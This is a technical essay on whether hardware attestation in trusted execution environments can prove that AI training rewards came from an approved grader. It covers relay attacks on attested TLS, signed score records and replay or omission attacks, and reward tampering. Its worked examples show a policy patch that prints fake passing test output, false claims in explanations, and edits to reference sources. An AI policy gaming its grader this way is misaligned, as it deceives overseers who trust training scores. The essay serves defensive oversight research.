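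A developer could also give the auditor one hash and deploy another version elsewhere. A transparency log defends against this. It is a public list that the operator can add to, but nobody can remove entries unnoticed because a hash tree covers the whole list. If the training program accepts only graders whose hashes are in the log, every version the developer uses leaves a permanent public entry. The developer can still add a bad grader, but an auditor can find the entry later and demand the source, provided that somebody looks and that the operator shows everyone the same list.

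### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Even with good reference values, hashes are an awkward way to express what an auditor cares about. Fixing a spelling mistake in an error message changes the grader's hash. The auditor may want to know, for example, that the grader never contacts the network, a property that many different programs could have.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic attestation in 2004. A trusted language runtime, of the kind that runs Java programs, would inspect the program or monitor it while it runs, and would attest to what it found. A grader could then change every week as long as the runtime kept confirming that the grader opened no network connections. The verifier still has to identify the runtime by its hash, but the runtime changes less often than the grader. The approach also requires a grader written in a language that the runtime can analyse, and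 a property that a program can check.

In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble suggested property-based attestation. In one version, a third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a certain property. The machine then proves that it runs a certified configuration without revealing which one, which would suit a developer who wants to keep the grader secret. Someone has to define the property precisely, examine each version, and revoke the certificate if a flaw is found. This is manageable for a property such as "opens no network connections". But "gives high scores only to patches that fix the bug" is condition F, and a certificate for it would be no more reliable than the certifier's tests.

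A more concrete variant for machine learning uses an attested program to measure a property of a model or dataset. The program could, for example, run the reward model on 1,000 held-out human comparisons inside a TEE and report how often the model's preferences match the human ones. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that existing systems of this type attest a static snapshot, so, like boot registers, they miss any later change to the weights.

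Their own system rewrites the program so that a monitor checks most memory writes and can report a violation. On a CPU, average running time rose by 7% for decision trees and 113% for small neural networks. Huang and colleagues instead hash every input that reaches the protected program, in order, so that a verifier who knows the intended inputs can detect an extra or altered one. This added 0.47% overhead to training a 124-million-parameter language model. This method suits a public dataset better than a grader whose inputs the policy generates as it runs.

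### Reward models on GPUs

A large reward model runs on GPUs, which a TDX report does not cover. If the trust domain sends the weights to an ordinary GPU, the host may be able to read or alter them there, and the report will be the same either way.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a general model, the composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from other attesters and passes it on. NVIDIA's H100 fits this model fairly well. In its confidential mode, the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that NVIDIA has certified. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests the report with a nonce, checks the report, and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.

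The GPU's report doesn't identify the reward model in its memory. That depends on the software in the virtual machine, which loads the weights. The same software also has to connect the GPU's report to the processor's. An auditor who receives a valid report from each device knows that both exist, but they could be in different buildings. So the auditor needs reference values for software that uses a GPU only after checking it.

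Attestation is harder to check when a reward model runs on several GPUs. The 140 GB reward model from the earlier example needs at least two standard H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for that generation assigns all eight GPUs in a server, with their switches, to one virtual machine. This keeps out other software on the server, but traffic on the fast links between GPUs is unencrypted, so the mode doesn't protect against someone who can tap the hardware. NVIDIA designed its later Blackwell generation to encrypt those links. A reward model that spans four eight-GPU servers has 32 GPUs and four processors, each with its own evidence, and no single signature covers the group. The verifier has to appraise every report and establish that none is missing.

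### A valid report from the wrong machine

The report and the scores also have to reach the training program over a network. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, usually protects this connection. The two ends first perform a handshake, in which they agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. They then encrypt everything else with those keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so that the training program can check what software is running at the other end. Many designs send the report during the handshake.

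Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested this approach in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*. They modelled seven choices for what the server puts in the free data field to tie the report to the connection. Four were single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the client's opening message, and the server's public key. The other three were combinations. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found that all seven let an attacker relay a report from another machine.

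This attack is a version of the cuckoo attack, with a network connection in place of a TPM. In the simplest case, the field holds only a nonce. The training program connects to the attacker's machine by mistake and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards it to the real grading machine, gets back a valid report containing it, and passes the report on. The signature, platform version, debug bit, measurements and nonce are all correct, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine, which can now send a score of 0.92 for every attempt.

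Putting the server's public key in the field blocks that version, because the attacker lacks the private key. The researchers' attack on this choice assumes that the private key has leaked, perhaps through a bug or because someone installed it from outside the TEE. The published vulnerability depends on the same assumption. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both TDX and SEV-SNP. CERT CVE's copy, *CVE-2026-33697*, explains that the product tied its evidence to the temporary TLS key and not to the channel, so an attacker who extracts that key can relay the session.

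The report alone does not guarantee that the machine it describes holds the keys that encrypt the scores. Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a report can be tied to a connection: the first shared secret, the keys for the rest of the handshake, and the keys for the application's data. Only the third level covers the scores. Their own repair reaches the second, and they doubt that any report sent during the handshake can reach the third. The application keys depend on a record of the handshake that includes the report, so the report cannot contain a value derived from those keys. The researchers therefore recommend attesting after the handshake, when the keys exist. Privasys, another affected vendor, made that change in September 2026.

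This is more serious if a private key can leave a TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rates designs as robust if they tie the report to the server's certificate, and as weak only if they use a bare nonce. That is reasonable if the key stays in the TEE. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to the public half of a key that the server creates for a single connection, and attests that key only if it belongs to a live connection on that machine. An attacker would then need more than the server's long-term key. But Sardar and colleagues argue that the tie must include a secret shared by both ends of the connection, and this design uses only public data. It was not among the seven designs they tested.

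*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can also divert a connection to a different server, without stealing a key, when the report replaces the ordinary certificate. The training program can then verify which software it has reached but not whose machine is running it. If the other machine runs the approved grader in a sound TEE, the scores may still be right. *TEE Anchor* treats the diversion as a threat mainly when the attacker can physically tamper with the other machine, and proposes that a machine's owner vouch for it.

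### What a valid report establishes

If the chip works as designed and its maker's keys are safe, a report that passes every check supports the following sentence:

*After the verifier issued this nonce, a genuine processor at an accepted security version reported on a TEE with debugging off, which started with this launch measurement, whose run-time registers held these values, and whose software supplied these 64 bytes.*

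## Tying a particular score to a particular computation

A valid attestation report contains no scores, so an auditor with the report and a file of rewards still has no evidence that the attested grader produced any of them. The grader can link the report to the rewards by putting a hash of the work it has just done in the report's 64 bytes of free data.

### Hashing the input and the result

Suppose the bug-fixing grader has just given attempt 17 a score of 0.92. It hashes the input, which consists of the patch, the test log and the policy's explanation. It joins that hash to the auditor's nonce and the score, hashes the whole, and requests a report with this value as the free data:

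free data = H(nonce || input hash || score)

A SHA-512 hash fills the 64 bytes exactly. The auditor, who has the input and the claimed score, recomputes the hash and compares the two. If somebody has changed the score to 0.95 or filed it under a different patch, the hashes don't match.

The processor signs whatever value it receives. A program could compute a score of 0, hash 0.92 instead, and get a genuine signature. The auditor can rule this out only because the measurements identify the program, somebody has read its source code, and that code hashes the input it scores and the score it returns. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* makes the same argument for safety filters. In its simulated attacks, verification detected all 10 changes to a line of the filter's code, all 100 changes to a byte of the report, and all 100 changes to the filtered response. Producing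 a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5.

The hash must cover everything that could change the score but isn't included in the measurements, such as reward model weights loaded after start-up or the random seed of a judge that samples its answers. The grader must also copy the input into protected memory before hashing it, to close the gap between measurement and use described earlier.

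### A protocol for parties who distrust each other

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this kind of binding for safety tests of a whole model. The model's developer does not want to reveal the weights. The auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them. Both send their material to an enclave that neither controls:

1. The enclave starts from a public image, generates a pair of keys, and publishes a report that contains the public key.
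2. The developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The enclave runs the test program on the model in a sandbox, so that hostile code in either cannot interfere with the hashing.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test material, publishes a report that ties these hashes to the result, and shuts down.

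The reports go into a transparency log. When the model later serves users, another enclave downloads the reports, loads the model only if its hash matches the audited model's, and attaches the audit result to each answer.

The printed protocol has a gap at step 4. According to the text, the final report covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the attestation function and publishes the result separately. An implementation of the pseudocode would prove that this test ran on this model, but anyone who controlled the publication could replace the score. Schnabl and colleagues also say that they leave out replay protection, which a real system would need.

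One study tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and 52.6% on ordinary CPU cores, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. The study attributes the small differences between the enclave and the CPU to random sampling, and the larger gap with the GPU to the compression and a different context size. The enclave does not seem to have affected the answers.

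### What grading inside a TEE costs

Schnabl and colleagues also compared speeds and prices:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 processor cores, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 processor cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| One L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the prototype in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU's $0.12 with the $2.61 cost of ordinary cores. Little of the difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from the protection itself. The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, and it cost about twice as much because Nitro required renting a larger machine. The rest of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU.

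The GPU comparison is irrelevant for a grader that only runs tests and applies rules, but decisive for a model acting as judge. If the judge processes 500 tokens per attempt, judging one attempt takes four and a half minutes in this enclave, and judging a million costs $29,000 there and $600 on the GPU.

Confidential GPUs remove most of the difference. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a rented H100 with and without protection. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger, calculated as a share of the protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, the usual measure of a slowdown, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

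Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found performance losses on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. The difference arises because, in confidential mode, each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In a test program that made about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. Bundling the submissions into one reduced the factor to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

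The other main source of slowdown is encrypted traffic between GPUs, which could affect reward models, although neither study measured one. A typical reward model takes a long attempt as input and returns a single number. Asad and Grunseid list long inputs with short outputs among the workloads that can lose 30% to 40% of their performance, because GPUs that share a model exchange a lot of data while processing the input. They found that input processing on a single GPU is almost unaffected. The 140 GB reward model from the earlier examples needs at least two H100s but would fit on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, so the newer chip might avoid this slowdown altogether.

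### Hashing everything that enters

A hash of the input and the result is only as reliable as the program that computes it. If a patch hijacks the grader that mishandles very long lines in a test log, the attacker's code runs inside the TEE. That code can hash the true input together with a false score and obtain a valid report. To establish condition B, that the grader ran unaltered, the verifier needs evidence about what happened between start-up and the score.

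EXIA, the system that Huang and colleagues built, collects evidence about what went into the program. They define a protected program as a state machine:

Encl = (Σ, S, s₀, F, ⊗, Δ, ε)

*S* is the set of states the program can be in, *s*₀ is its starting state, and *F* is the set of final states, which includes an abnormal stop, ⊗. Σ is the set of possible inputs, including interrupts as well as data. The function Δ: *S* × (Σ ∪ {ε}) → *S* gives the next state for each combination of state and input, where ε stands for a step the program takes without input. A run is a sequence *s*₀, *e*₁, *s*₁, *e*₂, *s*₂ and so on, where each *e* is an input or ε.

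If an attacker outside the TEE can affect the program only through its inputs, then a known starting state and a known list of inputs lead to a known result. The launch measurement covers the starting state. For the inputs, EXIA keeps a running hash, much like a TPM register:

new value = H(old value || hash of the next input)

A recorder with higher privileges than the program adds each input to this hash before the program sees it. An input that hijacks the program is therefore already in the hash when the hijack begins, and the hijacked program can't remove it. Huang and colleagues prove that if the starting state and the final hash both match values the verifier has calculated from benign inputs, the program ended in a trusted state.

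EXIA exposes a host that adds, changes or reorders inputs. But when the long line comes from the policy's patch, the host has delivered the test log it was supposed to deliver. The auditor calculates the expected hash from that same log, so the values match. Huang and colleagues treat a bug triggered by an expected input as a reliability problem, not a security violation. That is sensible when the verifier wrote the inputs, but a grader's inputs come from a policy that training rewards for high scores, so the excluded case is one of the most important for a grader.

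The verifier must also know every input, so an auditor of a grader would need a copy of every patch and test log, obtained through a channel the host cannot alter. The 0.47% overhead mentioned earlier, for training a small language model, was measured on a prototype running on an emulated processor with a batch size of 1, so it is weak evidence of the overhead on a real server. On AMD hardware, the overhead for two small image classifiers ranged from 0.44% to 5.89% in training and reached 18.3% in inference. The overhead was lowest with large batches.

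On the AMD machine, hashing took 1.51 milliseconds for each 4,096-byte page. A 50 KB record would need about 20 milliseconds, which is acceptable. Passing 140 GB of reward model weights through the recorder would take over 14 hours, so a hash tree would suit the weights better.

### Watching what gets written

Suppose the grading machine holds this month's reward model and last month's, and the auditor has approved both. A routing fault sends attempt 17 to last month's model. The launch measurement and the hashes of the input and score are all correct, but the wrong model produced the score. EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, is meant for this kind of case. It provides a proof of execution, which is evidence that a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Earlier proofs of execution were mainly for small embedded devices.

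Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that a monitor checks each write to memory outside the stack, the area for temporary local variables. The monitor also checks indirect calls, whose destination the program computes as it runs. The monitor is in the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it.

A request names an operation and supplies an input and a nonce. The monitor stores the input, authorises that one operation to write the output, and starts it. It records what happens in four flags:

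| Flag | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Begin | The monitor started the requested operation. |
| Finish | The operation returned. |
| Memory writes | No monitored write targeted the stored input, the monitor or the flags, and only the authorised operation wrote the output. |
| Indirect calls | No indirect call went to another operation, or into the monitor's region except at a permitted entry point. |

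When the operation returns, the monitor puts the input, the output, the flags and the nonce into the report's free data. The verifier rejects the result unless all four flags are 1. According to the paper's main text, the monitor blocks an unauthorised write to the output, but in its protocol listing the write proceeds. In both versions the flag becomes 0, so the verifier rejects the output.

In the routing example, a request for this month's model would return a flag of 0 if last month's model wrote the score. But EVOLVE might not detect the hijacked grader, because its rules let the authorised operation write anything to its own memory and to the output. If the long line overwrites the grader's variable *t* with 1, the approved code then calculates 0.92 and writes it as usual, and all four flags stay at 1.

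Limiting the damage from such a hijack is easier than detecting it. If a fresh TEE grades each attempt and then shuts down, a hostile patch can corrupt only its own score. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* similarly shuts down after each audit.

EVOLVE slows decision trees by 7% on average and small neural networks by 113%, in addition to the overhead of TDX itself. Each monitored write adds roughly half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much a program computes between writes. One small network took 3.73 times as long, while a larger one that computed more between writes took 1.31 times as long. The largest model occupied 29 MB.

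Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels, denial of service and physical attacks. Their design also cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, and it supports only programs that run directly on the firmware, without an operating system kernel. Both limits rule out a large reward model, because it would run on a GPU and NVIDIA's drivers need a kernel. A grader that runs in an ordinary Python installation is also ruled out. A small scoring program compiled for the purpose might work.

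### A signed record for each score

A score also has to reach the training program unchanged. The grader could attach a full attestation report to each score, but at 98 milliseconds per report, a million reports would take 27 hours of machine time. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a faster method. The TEE generates a signing key when it starts, the attestation report certifies the key, and the TEE then uses the key to sign each evaluation.

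For the bug-fixing grader, the free data would hold a 32-byte nonce and the 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the public key. The training program checks this report once and keeps the key. After that, it only has to check an ordinary signature on each score, which takes well under a millisecond. The record for attempt 17 could look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Episode number | 17 | The attempt that the score belongs to |
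| Input hash | 9c4e… | The patch, test log and explanation |
| Grader hash | 51b0… | The program, reward model and settings |
| Score | 0.92 | The value of *r* |
| Sequence number | 4012 | Rises by one with each record that this key signs |
| Signature | 7fa3… | Covers the five fields above |

Because each score has its own signature, the security of the connection matters less. In the relay attacks on attested TLS, an attacker who had taken over the encrypted connection could send a score of 0.92 for every attempt. With signed records, the attacker would also need the grader's signing key to do this.

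### Alteration, replay, omission and repeated grading

Altering a signed score is the simplest attack to expose. If an administrator changes the score from 0 to 0.92 on its way to the training program, the signature no longer matches.

Mislabelling is harder to catch, because the grader receives both the patch and the episode number from outside. The host could submit the patch from attempt 18 under the number 17, and the grader would sign an accurate record of the wrong patch. The training program can detect this by hashing its own copy of attempt 17 and comparing the result with the hash in the record. It normally has the policy's output, which it needs to calculate the update, but it may not have the test log. A practical record would therefore contain separate hashes of the patch and the log.

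The host can replay a score by saving a signed record of 0.92 and sending it again later. The signature is still valid, but the episode and sequence numbers are old, so the training program must store the numbers it has already accepted to detect the replay. A record from an earlier run fails the signature check because the grader made a new key when it restarted.

Missing scores can distort training even if every score that arrives is correct. In the earlier group of four attempts, the scores were 0.92, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful attempt counted as +0.69 and each failure as −0.23. If the host drops two of the failures, the mean rises to 0.46, so the success counts as +0.46 and the remaining failure as −0.46. The training program could detect the missing scores from a jump in the sequence numbers, for example from 4012 to 4015.

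Sequence numbers reveal a missing record only if the grader signed it. If the host never submits the two failures for grading, the numbers have no gap. The training program therefore needs to get the number of attempts from the program that launched them and wait for a record of each. It also needs a signed closing record with the final count, because no later sequence number would reveal that the last score is missing.

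Choosing among repeated gradings is the hardest of these attacks to expose. Suppose a faulty patch passes the tests one time in ten, depending on timing. If the host has it graded five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The host then forwards the passing record, whose signature, input hash and score are all correct, and discards the others.

The discarded gradings still used up sequence numbers, so the training program can detect the gaps and require the missing records. It can then apply a fixed rule, such as counting only the first grading of each episode. The grader could also reject any episode it has already scored, but restarting it erases its list of scored episodes and resets its sequence numbers. Saving the list to disk does not solve this on its own, since the host controls the disk and can restore an older copy. The restart does produce a new key,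 which needs a new attestation report, but this helps only if the training program checks why the old key disappeared before accepting the new one.

These checks assume an honest training program. A dishonest developer can run a second copy of the approved grader, let it score each patch many times, and hide its records from the auditor. Each copy has its own key and complete sequence of records, so hiding the second copy's records leaves no gap in the first's. To limit this, the auditor could require the developer to publish each attempt's hash in a transparency log before grading, along with the key of the grader that will score it. The auditor would then accept only that grader's first record for the attempt, so a lucky pass on the hidden copy wouldn't count. The developer could still choose which attempts to register, so the auditor would also need an independent count of attempts.

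### If nobody attests the training program

Condition E requires the training program to use the score that the grader returned. A signed record proves what the grader returned, but an unattested training program could check every signature correctly and then reverse the sign of the reward, as happened by accident in the case described earlier.

If the only adversary is an intruder on the grading machine, the developer can close this gap by testing the training code. The gap is much larger if the developer is the adversary. A developer who has promised to penalise insecure code could run the approved grader on every attempt, file a complete set of signed records, and train on scores from a different grader. The records would prove that the approved grader scored those attempts, but not that any model had learned from the scores or that the released model had no further training afterwards.

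To close this gap, the training program would also have to run in a TEE. For each update, it could check the score records and then attest to hashes of the weights before the update, the attempts, the score records, and the weights after the update. The auditor could follow this chain from the starting model to the released one, since each update should start from the weights the previous one produced. Any training outside the chain would break it. The enclave that serves users in *Attestable Audits* could check that the model it loads is the one at the end of the chain, because it already rejects a model with an unexpected hash.

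Training programs often shuffle their data, so they may not use the records in the order the grader signed them. *PAL\*M* handles randomly sampled datasets with multiset hashes, which depend on the items in a collection and how often each occurs, but not on their order. The same technique would let an auditor confirm that the training program used every signed record exactly once.

Within one server, this chain would add substantial but probably not prohibitive overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% when training on eight protected B200s, all of it from encrypted communication between the GPUs. They did not measure training across several servers, which large runs require. Hashing 140 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes over a minute, so a developer would probably hash them only at intervals and rely on the measured code in between.

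EXIA's method fits the training program better than it fits the grader, because an auditor who holds the attempts and the signed records knows most of the input the program should receive. However, Huang and colleagues tested it only on CPUs, with models far smaller than current ones.

Attestation would not catch a sign error in the approved training code, because the hashes would still form an unbroken chain. To find the error, somebody would have to test the program, for example by giving it a batch with known rewards and checking that the highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

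## Why approved code can still return a false score

The scores could still be false even if a developer closed every gap described so far by running the grader and the training program in TEEs, accounting for every attempt with signed records, and using a test batch to rule out a sign error. The grader works from a record of the attempt that was produced by something outside the grader. If that record is wrong, condition D fails, but the evidence for the other conditions is as good as it would be for a correct score.

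### Unaltered, authentic and true

The bug-fixing grader receives a test log from the sandbox. The log is unaltered if the grader received the same bytes that the sandbox sent, authentic if it came from the sandbox that was testing this attempt, and true if the tests it lists as passed actually ran and passed. Hashes and signatures can establish that the log is unaltered and authentic, but no cryptographic operation on the log can establish that it is true.

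A simpler case is a false claim in the policy's written explanation. Suppose the policy writes "I also tested this fix on Windows", although the sandbox runs only Linux. The sentence raises the reward model's rating from 0.6 to 0.9, which raises the score from 0.92 to 0.98. The signed record correctly ties that score to text the policy wrote, even though the claim is false.

People who store real-world records on blockchains have the same problem. A blockchain makes stored records very hard to change, so some projects use one for academic transcripts or for tracking waste. *Investigating Assumptions and Proposals for Blockchain Integration in the Circular Economy* (2023) points out that Bitcoin's consensus mechanism does not check whether a transcript stored there is genuine. Services called oracles bring outside data onto a blockchain. Some prevent manipulation during the transfer but do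 not guarantee that the data was sound at its source.

Attestation can provide evidence that an input is authentic and unaltered. If the approved grader rejects any log without a valid signature from the sandbox's key, an auditor who has read the grader's code and checked its measurement knows that the grader applied this rule. No similar rule can make the grader reject false logs, because a false log can be identical to a true one.

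### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt its own reward. They write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the set of parameters that determines how the function scores it. For the bug-fixing grader, Θ would include the constants 0.8 and 0.2 and the reward model's weights. One of the two ways is reward function tampering, which means improperly influencing the function itself, for example by changing Θ.

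In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designer wants only diamonds. One tile controls the reward for each diamond, and another controls the reward for each rock. Stepping on a tile switches its reward between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score.

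In practice, a reward function rarely has direct access to the state of the world. It works from an observation, so the calculation has two steps (in the simplest case, where only the latest observation counts):

observation = O(S; Θᴼ)

reward = R(observation; Θᴿ)

Θᴿ is the reward function's parameter set. Θᴼ describes how task-relevant features of the world turn into an observation. Reward-input tampering means improperly influencing the information the reward function receives, which pushes Θᴼ outside the range the designer intended. Some variation in Θᴼ is harmless. For example, a camera's picture changes when a robot turns its head.

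In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area, and the view covers only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by stepping on a special tile. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In their causal diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through Θᴼ and the observation to the reward, without passing through Θᴿ.

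Attestation protects Θᴿ, so it can help against reward function tampering, which breaks condition A or B. Reward-input tampering breaks condition D but leaves Θᴿ unchanged. Everitt and colleagues note that people can query a reward function as often as they like because its input is a string of bits, while the observation function is harder to query because its input is a state of the world. The same difference limits what a measurement can cover. R and its parameters are files, so a machine can hash them. It can also hash the part of O that is stored in files, such as the camera's firmware. It can't hash the lens, the tape or anything else that comes between the diamonds and the picture, because these aren't strings of bytes.

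An agent that acts on the same observations that its reward function uses has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to navigate. The bug-fixing policy has no such reason, since it has finished its work by the time the grader reads the log.

### How every check can succeed

Suppose the patch for attempt 17 leaves the bug in place and adds two lines to a file that the test program loads before it runs any test. One line prints "42 passed", and the other ends the process with exit code 0. The sandbox sends this output and the exit code to the approved grader, which sets *t* = 1. The reward model rates the patch at 0.6, and the score is 0.92 when it should have been 0.

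The score is false even though the auditor has made no mistake and the attestation report passes every check. The input hash in the signed record matches the auditor's own copy of the patch, log and explanation, and no sequence number is missing.

The example follows a general argument with four premises:

1. The attestation report and the score records contain only hashes, facts about the platform, and values that the attested software supplied.
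2. Each check compares these with reference values, with keys and certificates, or with copies of the same data.
3. The grader's only information about what happened in the sandbox is its input.
4. A false input can produce the same score as a true one.

Every check can therefore succeed even when the score is false. The hash comparison doesn't help, because the auditor has a copy of the same false log.

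Suppose past inspections suggest that 5 in 100 passing logs are false. If a new log passes every check, the auditor's estimate for that log should still be 5 in 100, because a false log of this kind passes the checks as easily as a true one. The records do preserve the patch for attempt 17, so the developer can't replace it with an innocent one afterwards. But someone has to read the patch, or a program has to analyse it, to find the line that ends the process.

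The first two premises follow from the format of the evidence. Attestation can therefore establish a true score only if the grader does not depend on its input for information, or if false inputs become much harder to produce.

### Signed sensors and authenticated feeds

One option is to attest whatever produces the input. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed a system for doing this on very small processors, like those in household sensors. They assume that malware may control all the ordinary software on the device.

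The verifier sends a random challenge and specifies where in memory the sensor program and its output belong. A hardware monitor controls a one-bit flag that no software can write to. The monitor sets the flag to 1 when the program starts at its first instruction. It resets the flag to 0 if an interrupt occurs while the program runs, if the program leaves its memory region before its last instruction, or if anything alters the program or its output before the proof is complete. The device then computes the proof, a keyed checksum over the program, the output, the challenge and the flag. The monitor adds only 44 registers and 302 small logic blocks to the processor.

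De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire sensor that sends the fire department a proof with each temperature and humidity reading. The proof establishes only that the expected program read the values from the fixed memory addresses that connect to the sensing hardware. Malware can't invent a reading without invalidating the proof, so their description of a sensor that "cannot lie" is fair as far as malware is concerned. But if someone holds a lighter under the sensor, the fire department receives a very high temperature reading with a valid proof, even though the room isn't on fire.

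Physical attacks are outside the scope of their design, and some of these attacks don't require anyone to touch the device. *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (Fu and Xu, 2018) describes how an attacker could trick someone into playing a music video on a smartphone, and how the sound would then alter the output of the phone's accelerometer. With more specialised equipment, an attacker can use electromagnetic waves to make a thermocouple's software display a temperature far below absolute zero. In both cases, the software could be exactly the approved version.

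The source itself can also be faulty. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, exploits it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Attesting the receiver would confirm that it runs the approved firmware, which contains the bug. Attesting a sensor therefore rules out some false inputs, such as readings that malware fabricated, but the auditor still has to check whether the sensor's surroundings and design were sound.

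Town Crier uses SGX to supply website data to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can release payments automatically. According to the project's site, users can trust the data without trusting any particular service provider, as long as SGX works properly. That makes sense for the delivery of the data, but SGX can't show that the website's data is correct. If a weather site publishes the wrong temperature, Town Crier will pass it on to the contract.

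Approved code can return a false score if the policy can influence the source that the grader relies on. Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer factual questions, and the grader checks its answers against an online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. A policy with web access could edit an article and then give a matching answer. An authenticated feed would still fetch the real page from the real server, and the grader would correctly find that the answer agrees with it.

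A related problem arises when a grader calls an outside AI service. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* suggests that its attested program accept only a specific certificate for each service, to show that it contacted the genuine one. In the paper's experiments, the safety classifier ran on an outside service, so the proof covers the request the program sent and the answer it received, but not which model produced the answer. The paper leaves it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. A developer who obtained the rating *q* this way would have attested only the grader's arithmetic and would be relying on the provider for the rating itself.

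Using several sources helps if they fail independently. If a policy has a 1 in 10 chance of fooling any one source, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling three independent ones. Some blockchain oracles use this principle by accepting data that many people recognise as accurate. But three test programs that load the same patched file are not independent, because one line in that file that ends the process fools all three.

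### Tasks whose outcome the grader can compute

A developer can avoid the problem by using tasks where the grader computes the outcome instead of relying on a report of it. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and the policy answers 83 and 97, the grader multiplies them and gets 8,051. The third premise of the argument no longer matters, because the grader's input is the policy's work itself, not a description of events elsewhere.

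Formal proofs are the most important case. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. The grader holds the statement of the theorem, the policy supplies a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it. If an attested grader runs the checker on the recorded proof, conditions A, B and C together guarantee D, because there are no outside events for the record to misrepresent. The grader still has to check that the proved statement matches its own copy and reject any unproved assumptions the policy has added. A person also has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which is part of F.

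Moving the tests into the grader's TEE wouldn't have prevented the failure in the bug-fixing example, because the patch and the test program share a process. Code in the patch can write the log and choose the exit code wherever that process runs.

A safer grader would run the patched function in a separate process, send it inputs, and compare the outputs with the expected answers itself. For a sorting function, it might send 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A patch that ends its process early returns nothing and fails. The expected answers have to stay where the patch can't read them. This method works well for bugs that affect a function's return values, but less well for bugs that affect files, networks or other programs, because the grader then has to inspect an environment that the patch may have altered.

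Many useful tasks have outcomes that no grader can compute. If a policy books a restaurant table, success depends on the restaurant's records and ultimately on whether a table is free that evening. A developer could build a copy of the booking site inside the TEE, where the booking is a database entry that the grader can read. The score would then be true of the copy, but success there might not carry over to the real site. That uncertainty is about the choice of task, so it has moved from D to F. The same applies to a robot that trains in a simulator.

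When people judge a task, the outcome is partly an opinion. A rater's device can sign a rating of 4 out of 5, which shows that someone with the rater's key entered a 4. It doesn't show that the rater read the answer carefully, or at all. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more likes. If that is right, the likes come from real people, but their total is a poor measure of how useful the content was.

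### Attesting the sandbox

Because the false log came from the sandbox, a developer might also try to attest the sandbox. It could run as its own confidential virtual machine, with a hash tree over its disk. An auditor could then confirm that the attempt began with the approved source code and test program.

To fix a bug, the policy has to edit files, and it may need to install packages or start other programs. After these changes, the contents of the sandbox no longer match any reference value, whether the attempt was honest or not. The developer could only supply a reference value for the final state by knowing in advance exactly what the policy would do.

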